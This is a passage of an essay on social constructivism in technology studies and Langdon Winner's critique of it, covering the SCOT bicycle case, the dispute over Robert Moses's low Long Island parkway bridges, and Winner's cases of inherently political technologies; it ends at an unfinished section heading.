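# Critiques of social constructivism for ignoring the political force of artifacts, and their bearing on optimism about adapting to AI

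## The constructivist account of how technologies get their form

In the study of technology, social constructivism is the view that groups of people give machines their form. Sociologists in Britain, the Netherlands and France developed it in the 1980s in opposition to the older idea that technology follows its own course. Critics, most prominently the American political theorist Langdon Winner, replied that it explained how people make technologies but left out what technologies then do to people.

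The older view, which historians and philosophers call technological determinism, is that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. The first claim, about origins, is that each machine grows out of the last, and engineers discover the next step more than they choose it. The second, about effects, is that once the steam engine or the computer exists, factories and governments have to reorganize around it. A person can reject the first claim and still accept the second. The distinction matters because the evidence that sociologists gathered in the 1980s was almost entirely about origins.

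The most obvious reason constructivists rejected technological determinism was that it fitted the evidence badly. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey (1997) found determinist assumptions in philosophers such as Jacques Ellul and Arnold Gehlen, and in a 1977 book by Winner himself. He noted that several empirical researchers had judged those assumptions wrong. Their case studies showed social choices at every stage from the first idea to the product on sale. Determinism also gave scholars little reason to study how a device was developed, because it implied that the device could take only one form. According to Brey, people settle many of a device's later effects while they are still arguing over it.

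Wiebe Bijker, one of the two founders of the best-known constructivist programme, also had a political background. In a published conversation, Vermeulen and Bijker (2018), *Ways of Knowing and Doing STS*, he recalls being part of a Dutch student movement that worried about military research in universities, the arms race and nuclear power. Someone with that history would understandably have little use for a theory in which nobody chooses the form technologies take.

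### From scientific facts to machines

In 1980 Bijker, then a junior researcher at the University of Twente, went to a conference in Graz and met Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist of science whose contract at Bath was about to run out. Twente had spare money for a foreign visitor, so Pinch went there. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) came out of that visit and argued that the study of science and the study of technology should use the same tools. David Edge, the Scottish editor of the journal that published it, suggested calling the approach the social construction of technology, or SCOT.

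The tools came from the sociology of scientific knowledge. David Bloor, at Edinburgh, had proposed a "strong programme" for explaining why scientists believe what they do. Under its rule of symmetry, the sociologist must be impartial between true and false beliefs and explain both in the same way. Pinch and Bijker illustrate this with X-rays, whose discovery physicists announced around 1900, and N-rays, which were announced a little later and turned out not to exist. A sociologist following Bloor can't say that people believed in X-rays because X-rays are real, and in N-rays because of wishful thinking. Nobody can look up the answer while a controversy lasts, so the sociologist has to find the causes of belief in things that were present on both sides, such as training, reputation and standards of proof.

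Harry Collins and others at Bath had turned this outlook into a method for studying scientific disputes, the Empirical Programme of Relativism. The researcher shows that the data allowed more than one interpretation, traces how the dispute ended, and relates that ending to the society around the laboratory. Pinch and Bijker applied the same method to technology in a paper that used a study of solar physics as its scientific example and the bicycle as its technical one.

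Constructivists treat a machine's success as they treat a fact's truth, as a result to be explained and never as the explanation. According to Brey, the analyst makes no claims about whether a device is really efficient or what it is really for, and may not cite its actual properties to explain why it sold or beat its rivals. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives the example of Bakelite, an early plastic. Manufacturers ignored it at first. After the First World War, sellers dumped surplus phenol, one of its ingredients, on the market. Production became cheap, and Bakelite became a successful rival to natural materials. Anyone who says that Bakelite spread because it was a good material has to explain why that was not enough a few years earlier.

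There is a sound argument for the rule. Saying that a device worked doesn't specify for whom or by what test, and people who want different things from a device will test it differently. Historians also compare designs long after one has won. By then, engineers have spent decades improving the winner while its rivals got no money or attention, so the winner really is better, partly because it won.

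The texts shift between a modest and an ambitious reading of the rule, though. On the modest reading, it advises analysts not to accept "it worked" as a full explanation. On the ambitious reading, the properties of things explain hardly anything. Brey reports two grounds for the ambitious reading: that the analyst has no independent access to the world, and that the world plays little or no part in settling disputes. The second is an empirical claim that could be wrong in a given case.

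Constructivists differed over whether technologies have effects of their own. Brey calls SCOT a "strong" constructivism because its proponents decline to credit technologies with any powers or effects of their own. Some of their allies went on to treat a machine as a kind of text that its readers interpret. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, whose work is labeled "social shaping", took a milder position and allowed that machines have properties and effects, usually relative to a particular setting. Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, who developed actor-network theory, objected to the special place that SCOT gave to people and counted devices and natural forces as actors alongside them.

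### How an analysis proceeds

An analyst who follows SCOT first identifies the relevant social groups, each made up of people who share one meaning of an artifact and so matter in explaining its design. Members need not build or even use the artifact. For the bicycle, these groups can include engineers, buyers and people who wanted bicycles off the road. The analyst then asks what problems each group saw in the artifact and what remedies anyone proposed for each problem. The result is a branching map of many designs, only one of which survived. Paul Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993) quotes the SCOT founders' description of this process as an "alternation of variation and selection".

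The map has many branches because different groups see different things, problems and uses in the same artifact, which is called interpretive flexibility. The founders held a strong version of this idea, which the handbook chapter *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* sums up as "There is not one artifact; there are many." According to Brey, the flexibility applies to a device's technical content, meaning how it works, as well as to what it is for.

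Closure is the point at which disputes over an artifact's design end and one form is taken for granted. Pinch and Bijker described two ways this happens. In rhetorical closure, people come to see a problem as solved whether or not anyone has solved it, often because an advertiser told them so. An advertisement for the Facile, a lowered version of the high-wheeled bicycle, promised "almost absolute safety", although its rider still sat high and well forward. In closure by redefinition of the problem, a design that few people want as the solution to one problem is accepted as the solution to another. Both kinds of closure depend on the relevant groups regarding the matter as settled.

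The last step is to connect the groups and their meanings to the wider society, for instance by asking why women's skirts were treated as fixed but the machine's frame as changeable. This is the least developed part of the programme. Rosen complained that the programme kept the wider society apart from the earlier steps, and Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, found that the research it inspired still centred on actors' choices and had added little about social structure. Bijker had tried to address this in 1995 with the "technological frame", roughly the shared goals, theories and habits within which a group deals with an artifact. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* presents the frame as his response to critics who said the account left out class, institutions, and economic and political systems. Winner's objection,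 about consequences and power, is related but broader.

### The bicycle

The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, which the British called the Ordinary and later the penny-farthing, had its pedals fixed to the front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once and moved the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference, about 14 feet for a wheel 54 inches in diameter. Riders who wanted to go faster at the same pedalling rate needed a larger wheel, but the length of their legs limited its size. A larger wheel also made the bicycle more dangerous, because the rider sat high up and almost over the axle, and a stone in the road could pitch him head first over the handlebars.

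The high-wheeled bicycle's riders were mostly rich young men, who rode more for sport than for transport. Herlihy, in *Bicycle: The History*, describes how its price and intimidating form betrayed the earlier hope of a "people's nag", a cheap mechanical horse for everyone. The handbook chapter says these men saw it as a machine with which to impress a lady, and its danger was probably part of the appeal. Women who wanted to ride kept mainly to tricycles, because skirts caught in the high-wheeler, the fall was long, and respectable opinion held that a woman should not be on it. Older men also had reasons to avoid it. Constructivists therefore treat the same bicycle as two artifacts, the Macho machine for the young men who rode it and the Unsafe machine for those who stayed off.

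Constructivists argue that the Ordinary's danger was a defect only for some people, whereas determinists treat it as a defect that engineers corrected. For the young men, the danger was part of the appeal, and as long as they were the buyers, makers had no strong reason to remove it. The pressure for a safer machine came largely from people who did not ride the Ordinary. UMSL traces some features of the modern bicycle to the interests of women cyclists and to how large makers thought that market was.

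Designers tried many remedies, but their sequence does not look like steady progress. H. J. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a chain drive to the rear wheel and, in hindsight, looks like the direct ancestor of every later bicycle, but it failed commercially. Several competing models sold respectably but are left out of the usual lineage. A historian can trace a direct line from the Ordinary through Lawson's machine to the present only by giving a commercial failure a central place and omitting some successes. A determinist could answer that Lawson's machine was a rough first attempt at the right idea. That may be so, but it has to be shown with evidence from the time, not inferred from the later success of chain drive.

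The air tyre is the programme's best example. John Boyd Dunlop, a veterinary surgeon in Belfast, introduced it in 1888 as a cure for vibration, which was worse on low-wheeled cycles than on high ones. Engineers found it awkward and impractical, many people thought it ugly, and some judged it dangerous because it slipped sideways on wet roads. Others preferred to reduce vibration by putting springs in the frame. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, so they saw no need for the tyre. When racers first used the fat tyres, spectators laughed until those riders won. Sporting cyclists cared a great deal about speed, and the tyre became standard equipment as a way to go faster. On this account, the dispute over vibration was never settled. People stopped pursuing it because the tyre had acquired another purpose.

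By 1898, nineteen years after Lawson's machine, "bicycle" meant two low wheels of similar size, a diamond-shaped frame, a chain driving the rear wheel and air tyres. This design gave young men the speed they wanted while keeping more cautious riders' feet near the ground.

The story is persuasive, and the people in it plainly mattered. But it also contains physical facts that explain more of the outcome than the rule of symmetry allows. With chain drive, a bicycle no longer needed a tall wheel to go fast. If the front sprocket has twice as many teeth as the rear one, a 27-inch wheel covers as much ground per turn of the pedals as a 54-inch wheel does without a chain. Princeton University's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation* adds that the rider's position relative to the wheels made the safety bicycle much more stable. Negotiation could not have given both groups what they wanted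 from a direct-drive machine. The racers also changed their minds about the air tyre for a physical reason, which was that riders using it won races.

A constructivist can rightly reply that winning races mattered only because a group of people had made racing the test. To explain the outcome, a historian therefore needs to consider both what the group wanted and what the tyre could do. This is close to the milder position of MacKenzie and Wajcman, which the bicycle case supports well. The case does not support the assumption that the world plays little part in settling such disputes.

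### The case for the approach

The best argument for SCOT is that it leads historians to causes that earlier histories of technology had no place for. Norcliffe, in *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry*, quotes older writers who attributed the industry's rise in Coventry largely to ingenious local inventors, prominent among them James Starley, and one who traced Starley's talent and industrious habits to his grandfather. Sociologists objected that such histories credit workshop owners with their employees' work, give inventors a clarity of purpose they seldom had, and leave out customers. The last objection has held up best. Buyers used inventions in ways nobody had planned, altered them, and ignored most of them. Historians who use SCOT therefore look for the people who refused to ride as well as those who filed patents.

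The constructivist approach also identifies alternatives. If the winning design was not bound to win, then at some point another might have won, and someone had a reason to prefer it. This is useful to know about machines that are still being designed, which probably explains why the approach spread so far outside sociology. *SCOT* (2005), an online essay, counted more than 700 citations of the founders' work by March of that year. Bijker told Vermeulen that engineers, nanoscientists and handloom activists find the vocabulary helpful because it stays close to what they see around them.

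Norcliffe, a geographer, accepts that society shapes technology and that users' views should be considered, but his study of Coventry suggests that other things shape it as well. The town had lost work in watchmaking and ribbon weaving, and its leading citizens offered premises and £2,000 to a sewing-machine firm willing to move there. In 1869 the firm began to make velocipedes, the bicycle's forerunners, after a founder's nephew brought an order from Paris. By 1880 Coventry had fourteen cycle makers and was the world's largest centre of bicycle manufacture. As constructivists would expect, this outcome was not inevitable, but it depended on a subsidy, a family connection and a pool of skilled workers, and very little on what riders thought a bicycle meant. Norcliffe thinks that inventors matter most in an industry's early years and consumers later on, when the product has stopped changing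 much.

He also doubts closure. A bicycle has continued to mean quite different things in China and the United States for a century after the arguments over it supposedly ended. If meanings are as flexible as the theory holds, it is hard to see why they should all settle at once in 1898. Most likely the physical design settled and the meanings did not, in which case closure describes how bicycles were built more than how people interpreted them. *Rethinking bicycle histories* (Cox, 2018) describes an unintended effect of the theory, which was meant to counter linear histories of technology. Popular writers took over the idea that the safety bicycle had "stabilised" and concluded that nothing important happened to the machine afterwards, so the theory helped give the linear history an end point.

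### The dispute over the history

All this assumes that the sociologists got the bicycle's history right, and Nick Clayton thought they had not. Clayton edited *The Boneshaker*, the journal of a British club for owners of old cycles, and had started the annual conference on cycling history. In 1999 Clayton opened the conference's tenth meeting with a paper, "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". In the published proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie called the paper a "devastatingly detailed" account of Bijker's historical inaccuracies and invited Bijker to respond.

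Bijker and Pinch replied in 2002, after Clayton had taken the case to *Technology and Culture*, the leading journal of historians of technology. Their title, "SCOT Answers, Other Questions", attributes the quarrel to a difference of purpose. A collector wants to know who built what and when, while a sociologist wants to know how people came to agree on what a bicycle was. This defence has some merit but cannot be complete, because an account of how people came to agree is still an account of what happened, and it must put events in the right order.

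A sociologist writing about the bicycle in the early 1980s had to rely mostly on histories by enthusiasts outside the universities, and there was reason to doubt them. *Bicycle Histories, they have a past, but do they have a future?*, a review of later books of the same kind, shows how authors repeated one another's claims without checking them, including a doubtful claim about a chain-driven "safety" bicycle of 1870.

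Some parts of SCOT depend on the bicycle case more than others. The vocabulary does not depend on it. Anyone can look for relevant social groups around a vaccine or a dam, and Bijker's own cases, as listed by Maastricht University, also included aluminium, the transistor, the Sulzer weaving machine and Bakelite. The broad historical claim, that several designs competed and that both riders and makers decided between them, would still hold if many of the dates were corrected. Herlihy, a historian of the bicycle rather than a sociologist, also describes the high-wheeler as a rich young man's machine that excluded most people.

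The detailed causal story is most open to challenge, especially the part about the tyre. Closure by redefinition requires that people first judged the air tyre as a cure for vibration and found it inadequate, and that racers then gave it a new purpose. If Dunlop's first customers had wanted speed from the beginning, or if ordinary riders had adopted the tyre for comfort before racers noticed it, nobody would have redefined anything, and this kind of closure would lose its standard example. The idea might still hold for some other machine, but someone would have to find such a case.

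Norcliffe remarks that SCOT's concepts are so broad that a questionable use of them is hard to refute. This helps explain why the theory's reputation largely survived Clayton's attack, but being hard to refute is a poor sort of strength. The bicycle case illustrates a constructivist explanation, but it was never a test that the theory could have failed. Pinch had already acknowledged a related complaint in 1996, that a plain narrative history would do the same job better. That complaint has more force when the narrative historians are the ones correcting the facts.

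## Winner's argument that artifacts have politics, and the dispute over the Long Island bridges

Langdon Winner made his main argument against explaining technology wholly by its social origins before SCOT existed. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1980) criticized an older, looser idea, common among social scientists, that what matters about a technology is the social or economic system around it, not the technology itself. Winner called this idea the social determination of technology. In its strict form, social determinism, it holds that social choices settle what a technology does and that the technology itself sets few limits. This is the opposite of technological determinism. Pinch and Bijker's paper came four years later, and Winner's best-known attack on the constructivists followed in 1993.

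Winner thought the idea was partly right. People who wrote about "the computer and its social impacts" often failed to ask who had developed the computer and for what purpose, and a scholar who did ask was less likely to fall into technological determinism. But taken literally, the idea implies that technical things do not matter at all, and that a scholar who has found the powerful people behind a machine has nothing left to explain. Winner suspected that social scientists found this comfortable because they could keep using their existing models of interest groups, bureaucracies and classes, and could treat a new technology much as they treated welfare policy or taxation. He wanted to keep those models but also study the characteristics of technical objects closely.

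Readers have often taken Winner's essay for a constructivist one. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, notes that Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, the sociologists of "social shaping", included a version of it in their 1985 collection and used its best-known example against technological determinism. The essay supports that use because it describes many people choosing between designs. But Winner was interested in how those choices affect everyone else afterwards.

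Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. A bridge has politics in this sense if its design gives some people power or access at the expense of others. He thought this could happen in two ways, which require different kinds of evidence.

### Designs that settle an issue

People sometimes settle a dispute in their community, or settle it in advance, by building something. Winner's famous example concerns Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s. Moses's parkways on Long Island were landscaped roads for pleasure driving, crossed by about two hundred overpasses. A few of these had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had specified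 the height to keep buses off the parkways. This would make it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, to reach Jones Beach, Moses's much-admired public park on the shore. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

Winner took another case from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 adding pneumatic moulding machines, which were new and largely untested, to the foundry of his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings than the old process at higher cost, so they failed as an investment in efficiency. But unskilled men could run them, and McCormick was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, whose local branch his skilled workers had organized. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

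For Winner, the important consequence in both cases came before any ordinary use. Moses's bridges carried cars and McCormick's machines cast metal, so someone who regards technologies as neutral tools, and asks only whether people use them well or badly, would find nothing to object to in either. The cases differ in whether the political aim shaped the design. Moses supposedly chose the dimensions of his bridges to serve his aim. McCormick bought the moulding machines to break a union, but as far as Winner tells the story, nobody designed them for that purpose.

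Winner admitted that these examples looked "almost conspiratorial", and he went on to cases that involved no conspiracy. In the 1970s disabled Americans drew attention to the buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing that kept them out of public life. Most of the designers had not thought about disabled people, but a flight of steps stops a wheelchair user whether or not its designer intended it to.

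The mechanical tomato harvester is his most detailed case of this sort. Researchers at the University of California had worked on it since the late 1940s. In one pass, it cut the plants off at the ground, shook the fruit loose and, in the newest models, sorted it electronically. Before that, crews of pickers had gone through each field three or four times, leaving unripe fruit for later. The machine handled tomatoes roughly, so plant breeders developed varieties that were tougher and, in Winner's judgement, less tasty.

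The harvester saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which a grower with a few acres was unlikely to earn back. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose substantially. Winner cites an estimate that mechanization had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers of the machine and the hard tomato had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner attributes the concentration to agricultural research at public universities, which had favoured large agribusiness for decades. A researcher there could work honestly on an obvious technical problem and still produce something that mainly suited large farms. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers sued the university, charging that it spent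 tax money to benefit a handful of private interests. The university answered that the same objection would rule out all research with any practical application. That answer has some force, since almost any useful machine helps some people more than others.

Winner compares the number of tomato growers at two dates, but does not compare tomatoes with a crop that people still picked by hand, so part of the fall may have had other causes. A high price also need not exclude small growers, who might share a machine or hire a contractor. Winner's claim that the harvesters were compatible only with highly concentrated growing is probably too strong. His more general position can still hold, because he classed the harvester among the flexible technologies, which people could have designed or arranged differently with different political results. He noted that the later addition of electronic sorters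 to the basic machine changed the balance of wealth and power again.

People can therefore influence a technology like this both when they decide whether to adopt it and when they decide which features it will have. Winner illustrated the importance of features with David Noble's research on automated machine tools. With record/playback, the tool repeats movements that a skilled machinist has made, while with numerical control it follows a program that an engineer can write in an office. The two systems had similar components, but the choice between them mattered a great deal for the relative power of managers and workers.

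People have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it. After that they invest money in it, build other equipment around it and form habits, and the original flexibility disappears for practical purposes. Winner compared technical innovations to laws, or to the founding of a state, because both set a framework that people live under for generations. A SCOT analysis largely ends at closure, but Winner thought the political consequences after that point deserved at least as much attention.

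### Technologies that come with a form of authority

In all these cases, a different design could have led to a different result. Winner was more troubled by inherently political technologies, which require, or are strongly compatible with, a particular kind of authority. Redesigning them makes no significant difference, so the important decision is whether to have them at all.

Winner took an early version of the argument from Friedrich Engels's 1872 essay against anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. Engels asked them to imagine that the revolution had happened and the workers owned the cotton mills. The cotton would still have to pass through several operations in different places, and the steam engine would still set the timing. The workers would have to keep regular hours and obey whoever coordinated the work, or production would stop. Engels thought the same was true of railways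 and of ships at sea. His collaborator Karl Marx, however, argued in *Capital* that machinery would eventually make the factory's hierarchy obsolete. Their disagreement shows that it is not obvious from the machines alone what social arrangements they require.

Engels also proved less than he claimed. His mill needs people to keep to a common timetable and somebody to coordinate them. It does not follow that an owner has to appoint the coordinator, that the coordinator has to answer to the owner, or that workers can't vote on the hours.

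Winner separated two claims that writers on the subject often treat as one. One is that a technology *requires* certain social conditions, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels. The other, weaker claim is that a technology *is strongly compatible with* certain conditions but could work under others. He also asked whether the conditions apply inside the technical system, as in Engels's mill, or in the society around it. Both claims also depend on context. A ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but the same ship tied up at the dock needs only a caretaker.

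Winner's clearest case of a requirement is the atom bomb. The bomb is so destructive that any state that has one, democratic or dictatorial, must keep it under a centralized and rigidly hierarchical chain of command. The requirement applies inside the weapons system, and Winner thought democracies had to work to stop the same habits of command from spreading into the rest of government.

Solar energy is his example of compatibility. Its advocates in the 1970s argued that it suits a more equal and decentralized society, because it makes sense to build solar equipment in small, scattered units that households and towns can understand and control. They did not argue that it requires such a society, and a large utility can also own a field of solar panels. Winner was cautious even about compatibility, and expected the results to depend on the hardware and on the institutions people created to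 deliver the energy.

Big industrial systems are harder to classify. The business historian Alfred Chandler found that nineteenth-century American railways needed a hierarchy of managers to move goods and passengers safely and regularly, and that in most cases the traditional family firm could not cope. Winner accepted that large systems are highly compatible with central control. He left open whether they require it, because advocates of self-management could point to car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia. If railways require central control, a society that wants them has to accept it, but if they are only compatible with it, people can choose a different arrangement and debate whether any loss of efficiency is acceptable. The same distinction applies to claims that AI requires a particular kind of authority.

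Winner's fullest discussion concerns plutonium. In the 1970s the nuclear industry expected uranium to run short, and one proposed remedy was to recycle the plutonium that reactors produce as a by-product. But criminals or terrorists might steal plutonium to make a weapon. To prevent theft or recover stolen plutonium, governments might resort to background checks, informers, wiretaps and even martial law, which would affect ordinary citizens as well as nuclear workers. Russell Ayres, whose legal study Winner used, expected growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

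Winner conceded that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, and a government could in principle recycle plutonium and guard it badly. But anyone who wants to use plutonium and prevent its theft needs strict security. Nearly everyone would want to prevent theft, so strict security is close to unavoidable. The prediction about civil liberties is much weaker. France has used recycled plutonium in power reactors since the 1980s and still has independent courts and an elected parliament. Using plutonium requires guards, vetting and some secrecy, but not a police state, and how far the security measures spread depends on the country.

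Winner also noticed that once a system such as a railway or power station is running, anyone who objects to how it treats people, on grounds of liberty or equality, is likely to hear that "that's no way to run a railroad". The need to keep the system working then outweighs other moral and political reasons, often before anyone has shown that the disputed practice is necessary. This may be the most useful idea in the second half of the essay, because it explains how a technology that is compatible with strong central authority, but doesn't require it, can still end up with it.

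### The evidence about the bridges

Critics have mostly ignored all this and concentrated on the bridges. Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Joerges traced Caro's account to conversations with two men. Caro reported, on the word of Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, that Moses had told Shapiro to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a Long Island planner, described noticing how low one overpass seemed, buying a yardstick and measuring the next at eleven feet by the kerb. He concluded on the spot that Moses had meant to keep buses out. Of the two men, only Shapiro had witnessed the decision, and he spoke to Caro long after it.

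In 1991 Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist of science, made a different criticism of the story, which he read ironically, as a piece of persuasion. Sociologists of technology held that a device's effects are open to dispute, yet they stated the effect of the bridges as fact. He thought a consistent constructivist would treat "these bridges exclude the poor" as one of several accounts of what the bridges can do, and would study how people came to accept it.

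As Joerges describes it, Winner's 1993 essay dismisses such exercises as frivolous at a time when technological systems are growing more precarious and threatening. Winner also told Joerges in conversation that his point was "not explanatory, it is about political choices". That defence is awkward because a political complaint about the bridges depends on their having had an effect, and whether they did is a question of fact. Woolgar was right that Winner had taken the effect on trust. But collecting more versions of the story would not have settled the question either, whereas anyone could have measured the bridges and compared them with the height of a bus.

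Joerges, a German sociologist, re-examined the history and found that parkways across the United States barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. The rule dated from the nineteenth century, when a parkway was a long park with a carriage drive through it and the authorities kept heavy wagons out. The one exception Joerges knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus lobby had won after a long fight. On this account, Moses could hardly have admitted buses to his parkways even if he had wanted to. American engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive, and that there was little reason to do so on roads meant for cars. Long Island also had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads, so people could get to the shore in other ways.

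Joerges was at least as interested in how the story had spread. He compared its spread to the children's game in which each player whispers a sentence to the next. In one German retelling, Moses became an architect, his parkways became motorways that were the only route to the beaches, and Winner became the man who grew suspicious and investigated.

In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, published in the same issue of the journal, Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied that the story was an urban legend that no amount of research would finally confirm or debunk. They nevertheless printed a bus timetable at the end of their article. Berry (2015), on a mailing list for historians of computing, recalled them saying they had thought of publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published".

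In the passage quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, Caro writes that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous". The timetable does not contradict this. To do so, it would have to show that buses used the parkway, or that the local roads were no slower. *Buttigieg's 'Systemic Racism' Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, an opinion piece by the historian Cannato, cites a 1937 schedule with several daily buses from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach, but this evidence has the same limitation. Both timetables do count against the cruder claim that people without cars could not get to the beach at all.

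In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell who had long doubted the story, checked it by comparing bridge heights. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, he compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway, one of the roads Moses built to take people to Jones Beach, with 20 on other parkways of the time, and found that those on the Southern State were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that they were usually at least a foot lower than bridges on other parkways, including the Saw Mill and the Hutchinson River. Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right.

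His comparison weakens the argument that Moses did only what every other parks commissioner did, because the others also kept buses off their parkways but had higher bridges.

### Intent, effect and persistence

The story usually combines claims about what Moses intended and what the bridges did with the claim that they kept doing it after he was gone. People tend to accept or reject these claims together, although the evidence is much better for some than for others.

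Shapiro's testimony and Campanella's measurements suggest that Moses wanted the bridges unusually low. He was copying the Westchester parkways and had no obvious reason to make his clearances a foot lower than theirs. But Kenneth Jackson, a Columbia historian of New York, rejects Caro's account. He cites Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, who attributed their height to cost. The dispute over intent therefore rests largely on secondhand reports of conflicting explanations from two insiders.

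Cost might even explain the difference Campanella found. Southern Long Island is flat, and on flat ground a higher overpass needs longer ramps or a deeper cutting for the road beneath, whereas in hilly Westchester the slopes can provide some of the clearance. A comparison with parkways on similarly flat ground would help test this explanation.

Cannato points out that less than 5% of the city's residents were Black in 1930, so keeping buses out would have excluded mostly working-class whites. This counts against a purely racial motive, but less so against Winner's version, which mentions class as well as race. Moses's prejudice is not seriously in dispute. Cannato calls him racially prejudiced, Campanella thinks his views were bigoted, and Joerges calls him a "structural racist". Caro also reported that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that Black groups found it very hard to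 get them, especially for Jones Beach. If that is correct, it is more direct evidence of racial discrimination than the height of a bridge. On balance, Moses probably did want to make sure buses stayed off his parkways, but how much race influenced this decision remains uncertain.

The evidence that the bridges had much effect is weak. While the ban on commercial vehicles was in force, the low bridges added little, because buses would have had to use the same local roads even if Moses had built every overpass fourteen feet high. People without cars also faced other obstacles, including the lack of a railway branch, which Moses had vetoed, and the price of the journey. In 1951 Moses reported to the mayor that low-income families were going to overcrowded Coney Island instead because of an 80-cent one-way fare. Joerges adds that Jones Beach stayed largely white even when many more Black New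 Yorkers drove, which suggests that the bridges were never the main cause, although he admits that he relied on correspondents' impressions. Participants in the dispute have documented timetables and bridge heights but have found very little information about who went to the beach and how they travelled.

The bridges' lasting effect is the best-supported part of the story. Moses died in 1981, and his bridges still stop tall vehicles. In April 2018, a coach full of students struck an overpass on the Southern State Parkway, which mangled the roof and injured dozens of people. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, describes the physical limit as enforcing the legal one. Drivers usually obey the rule and never reach the bridge, but this driver was on the parkway despite the rule, and the bridge stopped the coach.

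The bridges would matter more if New York repealed its ban on commercial vehicles. Officials could do that quickly, but full-height buses still could not use the road until somebody rebuilt the overpasses. In the 1920s the ban came first and made low bridges acceptable, but the bridges have since become a reason to keep it. In the mailing-list discussion that Berry joined, the historian Thomas Haigh quoted an encyclopedia entry that gives the low overpasses as the reason for the ban.

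### What is left if the bridge story fails

If Vollmer was right and Moses was only saving money, Winner would lose his best example of someone building a social aim into a structure. Joerges considers it the only immediately plausible example in the essay, and he is nearly right. McCormick had a social aim in buying his machines, but it did not shape their design. Winner also mentions the broad streets Baron Haussmann built in Paris to prevent street fighting, but only in passing.

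Most of Winner's argument would still hold if cost determined the height of the overpasses, because it does not depend on anyone's intent. The overpasses would then be like the flight of steps that nobody meant as a barrier. Engineers would have saved money without thinking about bus passengers, and built a road that buses could not use. Such cases are less dramatic than deliberate exclusion, but probably more typical.

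In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) insists that Moses's intentions play no significant part in his case, and that he doubts Winner's claims about technical artifacts of any kind. On his view, the power of a bridge or a building comes from the people with the authority to say who may use it, and hardly ever from its shape. The parkways support him up to a point, since it was mainly the ban that kept people out. But the flight of steps can keep a wheelchair user out of a building she has every legal right to enter, without any official saying anything. Joerges concedes that someone who tries to walk through a wall will end up with a bleeding head, and he admits that it is "peculiarly difficult" to find specific examples for his general position.

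The argument about inherently political technologies does not depend on the bridges. James Sumner, another historian on the mailing list, thinks the discussion of nuclear power answers the question in Winner's title better than the bridges do. Yet his classes always ended up talking about the bridges. He suspects this is because the idea of a racist bridge sounds contentious to newcomers, so taking a side becomes a way to express their identity. He also thinks many people who learned the principle from the bridges would still believe it if someone disproved the story, because they have since noticed plenty of similar cases. They may be right, but a principle that people keep believing after its main example has failed needs a better test. The tomato harvester could provide one, because researchers can compare the numbers of farms and jobs in tomato growing with those in crops that no machine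 could pick.

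## The critics' case that constructivism leaves out consequences and power

In 1991 Winner turned his criticism on the constructivists in his presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology, given at its conference in Puerto Rico. *Science, Technology, & Human Values* published the address in 1993 as "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". A black box here is a device people rely on without asking what is inside it or how it came to be that way. Constructivists were known for opening such boxes. Winner agreed that they had found many people and arguments inside, but he still thought the box "a remarkably hollow one".

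According to AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, which summarizes the address, Langdon Winner praised the sociologists for their empirical rigour and for questioning the arbitrary line between the social and the technical. He also thought they had shown that choices exist and that no outside force fixes the course of technology in advance. But he cautioned his audience that following the constructivist approach would mean giving up, among other things, older and larger questions from Marx, Lewis Mumford and Martin Heidegger.

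Winner criticized constructivists for neglecting the effects of technologies in use, considering only the groups that took part in design, ignoring the deeper causes of those groups' choices, and refusing to judge the results. Brey considered these criticisms mostly accurate for 1991, but argued that only the one about deeper causes applies to constructivism as a method of explanation. He thought the others concerned what constructivists chose to study, much as a botanist who ignores animals has a narrow subject but not a faulty method. Brey's distinction is useful, but he was probably too kind to the constructivists, because a group that designers shut out can be part of the reason for the design.

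### Consequences

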